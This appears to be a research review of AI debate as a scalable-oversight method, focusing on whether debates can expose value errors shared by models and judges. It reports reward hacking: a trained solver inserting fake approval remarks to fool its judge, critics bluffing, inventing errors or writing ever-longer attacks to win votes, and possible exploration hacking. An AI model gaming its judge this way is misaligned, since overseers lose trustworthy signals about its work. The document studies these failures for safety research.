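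Several things had changed since February, so it is hard to say why debate now helped. The researchers had dropped debates between two proposers because debaters had no reason to engage with each other when the judge scored each only on its own answer. They had also replaced problem sets that had too many wrong labels or that their models had nearly mastered. The new measure does not explain the gains, because ordinary accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points for the three pairs that improved in May. Stronger models probably account for much of the change. Qwen3-4B, the judge in the weakest May pair, was also a judge in February, and debate did not help it either time.

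A reader of the post objected that letting the critic agree makes this a more elaborate grading procedure, not an adversarial debate. The researchers accepted that the format isn't adversarial. It does have one advantage for studying shared mistakes, which is that when two copies agree on a wrong answer, the transcript shows the agreement, whereas a debate with assigned sides would show a dispute.

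### Training against a weaker judge

In all of these experiments, the researchers took existing models and told them how to argue. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model through debate, as the 2018 proposal had intended. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judge makes systematic errors, and over many rounds of training the model learns to exploit them. Its scores keep rising while its answers get worse, which is a form of reward hacking.

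The researchers trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both as a solver, which wrote solutions to mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and as a critic, which argued against those solutions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers left unchanged. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

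After each exchange, the judge voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favored the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Training in both roles updated the same weights. The rewards did not depend on the reference answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

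For comparison, they trained one model as a solver with no critic, and another by checking its final answers directly against the reference answers. Checking against the reference answers approximates the best result that any judge could produce. On the test problems, peak accuracy was 72.6% for the solver alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the reference answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth:

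(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is small and comes from four training runs with debate and three without. The comparison with reference answers is based on a single run. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they concede that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

They consider what happened after the peak more important. The solver that trained alone became less accurate as its reward kept rising, while accuracy with debate stayed near its highest point. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak accuracy is more useful than the two points suggest.

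To see whether the model was fooling the judge, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in this score during training. The score fell steadily when the solver trained alone and held up for much longer with debate.

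The transcripts show that the lone solver fooled the judge by inserting remarks that imitated the judge or a critic, as if someone had already approved its solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the solver did not develop this trick, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

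Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every exchange, because the judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The researchers therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think that without some such restriction, judge hacking is probably the normal result of training with debate. However, a word limit may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

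Even with the limit, the critic was not a reliable guide to the truth. It often conceded early in training that a solution was correct, but it rarely did so later. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this because they intend to keep only the solver's first answer once training is over. They would even accept a critic that lies if its attacks force the solver to produce better solutions.

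When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate and brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. By contrast, replies made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment without training. Replies may be most useful against a critic that has learned to bluff.

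Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained models through debate on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate in that experiment too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and this grew worse as training went on. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the easier problems that Wells and colleagues used. Their model could already solve most of these problems, so they had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

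The two experiments agree more than this contrast suggests, since the critic in the Google DeepMind experiment also exploited the judge until the researchers limited the length of its critiques. Carro and colleagues, who review both experiments, consider preventing such exploitation an unsolved problem. When a critic wins by exploiting the judge, the developer gets little evidence about whether the solution deserved the criticism.

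### Debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether debate training could correct a model that starts with a bad aim. They instructed the solver to give a wrong final answer. In one version with the weakened judge, they also instructed the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion, which meant defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. The judge had its usual instructions.

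At first the solver followed its instruction to mislead. It made unexplained leaps, gave final answers that its own working did not support, and sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. As training continued, it began to ignore the instruction and solved the problems normally. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a solver that had never received the instruction, even when the critic was also told to mislead.

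The model learned to ignore the instruction because the judge recognised correct solutions often enough that they received more reward than deliberate mistakes. The model could already solve many of the problems, so training only had to teach it to disregard a sentence in its instructions. This also happened without a critic, so it was not an effect of debate in particular. With the weakened judge, the critic made a difference later in training. The lone solver began to hack the judge after learning to ignore the instruction, but the solver that faced a critic did not.

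The critics' behaviour supports this explanation. In the main experiment, most critics were told to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode those instructions as well, because attacks earned more reward than confirmations. The critic that the researchers had told to mislead kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training because the weakened judge believed them. Training therefore removed an instruction to deceive only when deception lost votes.

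Kenton and colleagues call this "a relatively mild stress test" and leave misaligned behaviour learned in training to future work. An instruction is easy to override because it leaves the model's ordinary habits intact, whereas a learned value is part of those habits. Researchers could make the test harder by deliberately training a flaw into the weights before the debates began.

A solver that follows an instruction to be wrong also has a better answer and withholds it. The care-home advisers withheld nothing, because shared bathing was the best schedule they knew how to recommend. If the manager's votes had rewarded attention to privacy, training might have taught the advisers to consider it. If she had overlooked privacy too, her votes would have rewarded the schedule they already preferred.

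The test also assumes that the two roles compete. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win. They start from models that they believe are not misaligned enough to collude. But a critic that tries its hardest can still miss an objection because it does not recognise it as one.

### Final answers, tests and puzzles

In these experiments, the judge needs help because it is less capable than the debaters, but the answer key still comes from outside the debate. A program compares the solver's final answer with a reference answer for the mathematics problems, runs test cases for the programming tasks, and compares the proposed grid with a hidden one for the puzzles. Two copies of a model can make the same error in any of these tasks, but the answer key will reveal it.

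Among these experiments, the programming tasks come closest to involving a question about what someone wants, and the researchers treated such cases as defects. Elasky and Nakasako found that 171 of the 1,140 tasks in their original programming set had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous specifications. Debate was unexpectedly useful here, because when two models disagreed about a solution, their dispute often pointed to a real ambiguity in the task, which consultancy tended to miss. After the researchers cleaned up the set, the judge's accuracy rose by 20 to 25 points. The repairs made the answer key more reliable by removing doubt about what the task's writer had wanted.

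A test suite also covers only the requirements someone thought to include. Brown-Cohen and Kenton observe that users want code to be easy to maintain as well as to pass its tests. In the care home, a program could check that every resident gets two baths a week and that no carer is scheduled to be in two places at once. The advisers' schedule could pass both checks, because neither covers privacy.

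Elasky and colleagues only hypothesize that their results transfer to tasks without a programmatic check, and they leave testing this to further work. Kenton and colleagues list "subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks for which debate is most needed, but they warn that debate may work differently on such tasks than on mathematics. They expect an AI judge to have more difficulty telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive or flattering one when it has no objective standard to refer to.

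For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with smaller models and using the opinions of a more powerful AI judge, which takes no part in the training, in place of reference answers. If that judge also gave privacy no weight, the experiment would record the shared-bathing schedule as correct.

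## Why these experiments cannot register a shared value error, and the replies

A debate experiment can miss a shared value error for two reasons. Its answer key may have nothing to do with values, and its rules may ensure that somebody defends the correct answer whatever the debaters believe. Many of the experiments described so far have both features. Set out in steps, the argument against them is:

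1. The score is the rate at which verdicts or answers match an answer key.
2. The key does not depend on anybody's values.
3. Somebody always objects to a wrong answer, because the experimenter has assigned the sides or pays a critic to object.
4. The correct answer is already among the options.
5. The score therefore stays the same however far the debaters' values are wrong together.

An answer key that doesn't depend on values is almost enough to establish that these experiments cannot register a shared value error. If the key is a program's output, an adviser that gives privacy no weight can score as well as one that ranks it properly. Guaranteeing an objection and listing the correct answer also hide factual errors that the debaters share. If an experimenter replaced the science questions with questions about the care home's charter and still told one debater to defend each answer, the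 key would depend on values, but the score would show little about whether the debaters shared an error.

All the experiments described so far use a key that is independent of values. They differ in the other two respects:

| Design | Is somebody bound to object to a wrong answer? | Is the correct answer bound to be among the options? | Does the score depend on whether the debaters make the same factual errors? |
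|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-story debate with assigned sides | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open debate with two answers, where the opponent must take the other one | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two debaters who each write a program | No | No | Yes |
| A proposer, and a critic that may agree | No | No | Yes |
| Debate training on mathematics, with a critic paid to object | Nearly always | No | Yes |

In the mathematics experiment, a critic rewarded for objecting will usually raise an objection, but if it shares the solver's blind spot, the objection will be wrong. The last three designs can therefore detect shared errors of fact. To detect value errors with them, the experimenters would also need an answer key based on a stated standard of value, as Cotra's sandwiching proposal would allow.

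The argument has one small gap, which is that a model's values can affect how well it performs on factual questions. For example, a debater with a strong aversion to lying might defend wrong answers badly, which would make the judge's task easier. But a score that rises for this reason reflects the debater's attitude to lying, and would be poor evidence of whether both debaters rank privacy too low.

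### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of design matters. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and each debater, when free to choose, picks the wrong one 10% of the time. The judge accepts the debaters' answer when they agree, and sides with the correct debater 85% of the time when they disagree.

Let c be the error correlation, running from 0 if the debaters' errors are independent to 1 if they always err on the same questions. The probability that both are wrong is

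0.1² + c × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09c

The probability that both are right is 0.81 + 0.09c, which leaves 0.18(1 − c) for disagreement. The judge is right whenever both debaters are right and in 85% of disagreements, so accuracy with free choice is

0.81 + 0.09c + 0.85 × 0.18(1 − c) = 0.963 − 0.063c

If the experimenter assigns the sides instead, the debaters argue against each other on every question, and the same judge is right 85% of the time whatever c is.

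| Error correlation, c | Both debaters wrong (%) | Debaters disagree (%) | Accuracy with free choice (%) | Accuracy with assigned sides (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 96.3 | 85.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 |

When debaters choose their own sides, an experimenter who knew their error rates and the judge's accuracy when they disagree could calculate c from the score. A few hundred questions would be enough to distinguish a score of 96.3% from one of 92.5%. When sides are assigned, no number of questions would reveal c, because the score does not depend on it.

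Assigning sides is the more lenient test on the questions that matter here, although its lower score in every row may make it look stricter. When both debaters would have chosen the wrong answer, the judge is never right if the debaters choose their own sides, but is right 85% of the time if sides are assigned. This is because the experimenter has made one debater argue against the wrong answer, which neither would have done by choice.

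The 85% may not hold on those questions. Questions that mislead both debaters are probably harder for the judge too. The debaters may also argue less persuasively for an answer they reject, a possibility that researchers have examined with moral questions. Either way, accuracy with assigned sides would fall a little as c rose. But the experimenter could distinguish this from an ordinary weakness in the judge only by also asking each debater, before assigning the sides, which answer it would choose.

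### When the debaters agree

The example assumes that the judge accepts whatever the debaters agree on. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, make nearly the same assumption about their own procedure and test it. Two models from different developers answer a difficult multiple-choice question. If their answers differ, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns, then a weaker model gives the verdict.

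The researchers assume that this judge will almost always follow an agreed answer. GPT-4o-mini did so in 363 of 365 cases with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and in all 242 cases with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. On its own it had answered only 11 to 25% of the questions correctly, depending on the test, so it had little basis for overruling two stronger models. The procedure's accuracy is therefore approximately

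P(both end up right) + q × P(they still disagree)

where q is the judge's accuracy when a disagreement remains. This has the same form as the free-choice accuracy in the worked example. Cases in which both models end up wrong, which the researchers call agreement traps, contribute almost nothing.

Such cases were common. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 reached agreement on almost every question, but on the hardest test only 38.6% of verdicts were correct with GPT-4o-mini as judge, so most of their agreements on that test must have been wrong. Averaged over all tests, judges and pairs of models, the procedure was still more accurate than a debate in which each model had to keep defending its first answer (62.1% against 49.2%).

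Each of these agreement traps began with a disagreement in which one model had the correct answer and later gave it up. The researchers kept only the questions that exactly one of the two models initially got right, which excluded any question that both got wrong. This is like scoring the judge in the worked example only on disagreements, where accuracy is 85% for any c below 1. A higher error correlation would leave fewer questions to test but would not change the score. Jiang and colleagues warn that false consensus could lead people to rely too much on the result, and they ask for safeguards against it.

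The judge can reasonably follow two stronger models that agree. In the worked example, an agreed answer is correct 98.8% of the time if the debaters' errors are independent and 93.1% of the time if c is 0.6. How much the judge should trust agreement depends on c, which the transcript does not show. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, raise a similar problem about using AI agents for safety research. The agents share weights, data and training methods, so their findings may be wrong together, and a reviewer who treats the findings as independent will be overconfident. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate will solve this, because debate has no good method for combining correlated evidence.

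### Whether the judge can supply the values

A defender of debate can accept all of this and reply that debate is not designed to depend on the debaters' values. The judge decides by its own values, and the debaters argue to win its vote. A debater that does not care about privacy still has a reason to mention it if the judge cares, because mentioning it helps the debater win. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which people's judgement is reliable. If debate does this for questions of value, a value error shared by the debaters but not the judge will do no harm, and experiments do not need to test for it.

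Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, provide a mathematical model in which this reply can be made precise. A list of features describes the world, and the question asks for the value of a function f of those features. For the care home, f might be how acceptable the bathing schedule is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the features might be its cost, the risk of falls and the loss of privacy. The debaters see every feature. They propose answers a₁ and a₂ and then take turns revealing one feature at a time. The judge forms an estimate, f̂, from what they reveal, and the first debater's reward is

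|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

The second debater's reward is the negative of this. A debater therefore gains when the judge's estimate is closer to its own answer than to its opponent's, whatever either debater prefers. Kovařík and Carey prove that if f depends on no more than N features and each debater can reveal N of them, the best strategy is to give the true answer. Either debater could reveal everything relevant without the other's help, and so could expose a false answer. In the care home, three turns each would be enough, even if neither adviser gave privacy any weight.

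Some experimental evidence suggests that rewards can outweigh a debater's own aims. When Kenton and colleagues instructed a solver to give wrong answers to mathematics problems, training against the judge overrode the instruction. But the proof assumes that the debaters can find every relevant feature, that the judge understands what each one implies, and that the judge's f is the correct function. Any of these assumptions may fail when the debaters share a value error.

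Training can reward an objection only after a debater has tried it. Suppose an adviser brings up privacy in one speech out of every 10,000. In 5,000 speeches, the chance that it comes up at all is about 39%, and one success will barely change the model's behavior. The real odds for privacy are surely much better, because human writing contains many complaints about it, and a model trained on that writing can predict that a manager will care. The reply is therefore most convincing for familiar values, and less so for a consideration that people have rarely written about or that applies to the case only through a long chain of consequences.

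Buhl and colleagues treat a related problem, exploration hacking, as a major gap in their safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training will not reinforce it. Two debaters with the same value error could leave the same strategy untried unintentionally. One proposed check, which would apply to both situations, is to stop training one debater while continuing to train its opponent. If the first debater's reward then drops sharply, the opponent has found an objection that the earlier debates left out. The researchers concede that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence that a model has explored its options.

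Kovařík and Carey suggest a warning sign that takes less work to check and also needs no answer key. If changing who speaks last makes a large difference to the rewards, the debate is probably far from the truth. This could expose a debate decided by surprise or bluff. It would not help with the advisers, because a debate in which neither of them mentions privacy may have the same result in either order.

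A debater may also raise the right objection and fail to get it across. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes unfair questions, on which one side needs a much longer argument than the other. If an answer is correct only when K conditions all hold, the honest debater must reveal K features, while the opponent need only avoid revealing them. Similarly, the objection to shared bathing might convince the manager only once she has learned that the two baths are in one room, that no curtain divides them, that the timetable puts two residents there together, and that the residents did not choose their companions. If the debate ends after three of these points, she may still approve the schedule.

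Even a judge who notices a flaw may not act on it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment on debates in which one debater's case included a cognitive bias. Only 13 of 194 explanations that judges wrote directly alluded to the bias. Those 13 judges sided with the biased debater 62% of the time, about as often as judges who mentioned neither a bias nor any other flaw in the reasoning (64%). Judges who pointed to some other flaw did so less often (47%), though there were only 19 of them. A cognitive bias is not a value error, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that people who see an objection will give it proper weight.

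The reply fails completely when the judge has the same value error as the debaters. Suppose the charter implies an acceptability of 0.2 for the shared-bathing schedule, but the judge is a manager who regards privacy as a luxury and leaves it out of her function, so she would put the acceptability at 0.8. If the debaters reveal everything, she will learn that residents see one another undressed and still arrive at 0.8. The debaters' best strategy will therefore be to propose 0.8, and the error of 0.6 will remain however long the debate lasts. Kovařík and Carey discuss judges who begin with biased beliefs about the world, which further evidence may correct, but evidence about privacy cannot correct a judge who gives privacy no weight.

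Training would make matters worse in that case. An adviser that began with sound values would learn to leave privacy out, because speeches about it would win no votes and use up limited space. Rewarding debaters for winning votes can make a badly motivated debater useful when the judge is good, but it can also train a well-motivated debater to serve a bad judge. UK AISI asks whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to more confident raters. That might help where confident raters are more often right, but it would also strengthen the influence of a manager who is certain that privacy does not matter.

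The reply that the judge supplies the values therefore changes what an experiment needs to test. The debaters may not need sound values if training leads them to find every objection that would change the judge's mind, and if the judge has sound values and can follow those objections. Researchers have tested versions of these conditions for arithmetic slips and faulty programs. They would have to test the conditions separately for objections about values, using a judge whose values they had already compared with the standard.

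### Always appointing an opponent

Another reply is that if assigned sides make debaters voice objections they do not endorse, developers should assign sides in real use as well. A lawyer can argue well for a client whose cause she dislikes, and an adviser told to oppose shared bathing might raise privacy as an objection without giving it any weight.

In the worked example with c = 1, the debaters always agree, and they are wrong on 10% of questions. Appointing an opponent every time would correct 85% of these errors, or 8.5 per hundred questions, but it would also lead the judge to reject 15% of the debaters' correct answers, or 13.5 per hundred questions. Overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 85%. The policy would still be worthwhile if accepting a shared error did at least 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer, which is quite likely for a schedule that will affect every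 resident for years.

The 85% in this calculation comes from cases in which the correct answer was one of two options. An opponent told to defend single bathing is given the correct answer, but one told only to find fault with a sixty-page schedule has to discover the fault, and may instead object to the wet floor or the length of a carer's shift. If the manager finds these objections weak, she may approve the schedule with more confidence than before.

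Carro and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their own experiment. Because their debaters argued for fixed, assigned statements, the results show how judges do on average, not how they would do against the worst claims a debater could choose. Assigning statements also leaves the best unassigned objections untested.

### Facts as a substitute for values

Many disputes about values are partly about facts. Kovařík and Carey give the example of choosing a restaurant. They define the error of an answer as how dissatisfied the person would be with that restaurant, which turns a question of taste into a factual question about how satisfied that person would be. If debate is good at bringing out facts, it should help with this kind of question too.

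It should, and the experiments with hidden stories support that part of the claim. But in those experiments the debaters know more than the judge, while on such questions the judge usually knows more about her own preferences than they do. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters with imperfect information as an extension of their model, and they consider it especially relevant to human preferences. Values also influence which facts the debaters present. Debaters who are asked about a lighthouse keeper's motive know what to look for in the story. A request for a good bathing schedule doesn't specify which facts matter, so two advisers who give privacy no weight will bring up staffing instead.

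A more modest suggestion is that shared errors of fact can stand in for shared errors of value. The mechanism is similar, in that two copies of a model hold the same mistaken view, neither objects, and the judge accepts the result. Errors of fact are also far easier to score, as in Elasky and Nakasako's debates, where both debaters had written wrong programs.

These experiments are better evidence when debate fails than when it succeeds, though. If debate cannot expose a shared mistake that a simple test case would reveal, it is unlikely to expose one that no test can reveal, whereas a success may depend on having that test case. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped only when the judge treated their statements as claims to verify. A judge can verify a claim about a program by working through an input, but she cannot verify that way the claim that privacy outweighs a saved shift.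 For that, she has only the charter, if there is one, and her own sense of what matters.

The causes of the errors may also differ. On mathematics problems, developers can train a model against known answers, so errors that checking can reveal tend to become rarer. Bowkis and colleagues contrast such tasks with "fuzzy" ones, which lack clear criteria and on which experts may reasonably disagree. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically wrong, and training on human approval then leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. If the raters who trained the debaters had the same blind spot as the judge, that blind spot would have produced the error in both the debaters and the judge. The error correlation measured on mathematics or programming could therefore underestimate the correlation on questions of value. Several teams have measured how often models make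 the same mistakes, which is the next step in settling this.

### What the safety case asks of the experiments

The last reply is that the experimenters never claimed to test values, which is largely true. Michael and colleagues warned that ethical questions might behave differently, and Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could check the answers. The problem comes when someone cites the results to support a broader claim, so it helps to look at an argument that specifies what trial debates are supposed to establish.

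Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company and that the company has trained through debate. Their safety case rests on four claims:

- Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- A system that plays the game this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low once the company is using the system.
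- The setting is one in which a few errors cannot cause a disaster.

The argument uses trial debates to support the claim that good play produces correct answers. To defend that claim, the researchers describe an ideal procedure, M, which would follow every argument and counterargument and put each line to a simulated human judge. Running M would take far too much computation, so a real debate has to reach the same result by following a single line of argument. The developer must therefore show that debate matches M and that M is usually right.

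A shared value error could undermine either part. If only the advisers give privacy no weight, M would still reach the right answer, because M includes every argument and one of them concerns privacy. A real debate could still fail by not matching M, perhaps because the advisers never found that argument during training. If the manager gives privacy no weight either, M fails too, because she is the judge on every path and rejects the objection wherever it appears, so even a debate that matched M perfectly would reproduce her error.

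Buhl and colleagues focus on systematic judge error because they expect random errors to cancel out over the course of training. They would use trial debates to show that the systematic error is small. In a field such as mathematics, researchers can compare people's verdicts with the truth, but the safety case lists as a possible objection that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can verify the answer. In those fields, researchers could check whether verdicts look reasonable and whether judges fall for known biases. These checks would miss biases that nobody knows about, and nobody has established how small the error needs to be. Buhl and colleagues leave value judgements out of the case partly because they expect people to be less systematically biased about AI research than about morality.

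Even in a safety case designed around debate, experiments with answer keys support one assumption about the judge, in fields where the answers can be checked. They are not meant to show that the two debaters have sound values. The safety case also excludes value judgements, so a developer cannot extend it to an adviser on care-home schedules.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a way to tolerate a judge who is sometimes systematically wrong. He assumes that the judge errs on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on up to a fraction ε of questions. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only when her argument would hold despite any set of errors of that size.

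This could help even when the manager shares the advisers' error. If privacy affects only a few of the questions she normally decides, Bob could overrule her on those and defeat the schedule. He would not have to value privacy, because he would be looking for whichever changes hurt Alice most. But a debate about bathing might consist almost entirely of questions that involve privacy, and a manager who is wrong on 2% of ordinary questions could be wrong on most of these. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that trained debaters would choose different questions from the ones people normally receive. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and its author is less sure what would happen with realistic ones.

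Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and AI safety, asked in a comment on the post how an experiment could measure ε when many of the important questions have no known answers. Irving replied that people sometimes give better answers when they have more time, expertise and colleagues, and that comparing ordinary verdicts with the better ones would give a rough idea of ε. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower it slightly. The first method could in principle be applied to questions of value, where it would catch errors that people correct on reflection but miss any that persist however long the same people reflect. The second measures only how much caution is possible before the system stops making progress.

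Wei Dai goes further and doubts the safety case itself. Debate may present judges with questions unlike any they have considered, and people faced with such questions have to fall back on philosophical reasoning, which is slow and depends on where it starts. People accept mistaken philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them, as the lasting disagreements among professional philosophers suggest. On this view, a debate could change the judge's values for the worse while she felt that she was learning something.

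Irving broadly agreed with the concern but was more optimistic. He compared the situation to Newtonian physics, whose limits began to show long before anyone had a theory to replace it. A debate might similarly establish that a question is outside the range where human judgement is reliable, and the system could then decline to answer. Another participant argued that some ethical questions may have no correct answer, only choices for people to deliberate about, and that this is a separate problem from making debate work.

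Declining to answer would be sensible when everyone recognises that a question is difficult, but people who share a value error may not see any difficulty. The manager who regards privacy as a luxury and the advisers who agree with her would see an ordinary question about staffing, and none of them would have a reason to mark it as uncertain.

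## Evidence that AI models make the same mistakes

To measure how often models are wrong on the same questions, researchers usually test them outside a debate and compare their mistakes using an answer key. The largest comparisons use exam questions. They show how much errors overlap on matters of fact, and whether choosing the debaters and the judge from different developers would help.

### Agreement and error correlation

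The rate at which two models agree is a poor measure of their shared errors, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. They will match on 82% of questions without having any weakness in common.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share is

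c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

k is 0 for independent errors and 1 for models that always err on the same questions. If two models are each 90% accurate and match on 82% of questions, c_exp is also 0.82, so k is 0. If two models are each 60% accurate and also match on 82% of questions, c_exp is 0.52 and k is 0.30/0.48, or about 0.63. Only the less accurate pair tends to make its mistakes together. For two equally accurate models, k is the same quantity as c in the worked debate example.

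On multiple-choice tests, error consistency counts two models as matching even if they choose different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, avoids this problem. For each option, it multiplies the two models' probabilities, then adds up the products. It then averages over all questions and corrects for chance in the same way as k. The correction assumes that a model's wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options. But exam writers often include one tempting decoy, so two models can score above zero because both choose it. They would still give the same wrong answer in a debate, but the cause might be the question rather than a flaw the models share.

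### Hundreds of models on the same exams

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Their data came from two public leaderboards that use questions from MMLU, the exam collection also used in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment.

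| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong (%) | Expected from random wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60.0 | 33.3 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3 | 12.7 |

Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard exceeded the random level, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not values of k. But they suggest that when two debaters are both wrong, they will often defend the same wrong answer, so neither has a reason to attack it.

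More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, using CAPA and two tests of reasoning and knowledge. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. All these models date from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, the models that developers would now want as debaters make more similar errors than these figures indicate.

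Goel and colleagues found that AI judges also give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. They had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges showed this pattern, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). These findings are correlational, and Goel and colleagues note that nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

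Kim and colleagues tried using a model's answers to exam questions as the answer key. The model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which got no credit for correctly answering questions that it had got wrong. Kim and colleagues could measure these errors because they also had the real key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a more powerful AI judge could replace reference answers on tasks that have none. Such a judge could introduce the same errors, and there would be no real key to check it against.

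### Adding more judges

A developer might hope that a large enough panel would outvote any one judge's mistakes. Whether it can depends on how much the mistakes overlap. Suppose that each of K judges errs on a fraction ε of questions, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give the variance of the panel's error as

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

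The panel's error on a question is the share of its judges who are wrong. On average this share is ε, however many judges there are. The variance indicates how far the share strays from ε on individual questions, and it is large when the judges tend to be all right or all wrong together. If ρ is 0, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/K, and a majority of a large panel of good judges will hardly ever be wrong. If ρ is 1, the term in square brackets equals K and cancels the 1/K, so the panel is no better than one judge. For values in between, the variance can never fall below ρε(1 − ε). With ε at 10%, the formula gives these variances:

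| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.066 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.058 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.090 |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, going from ten judges to a hundred barely reduces the variance of their average error, and even an unlimited panel has a higher variance than two independent judges would.

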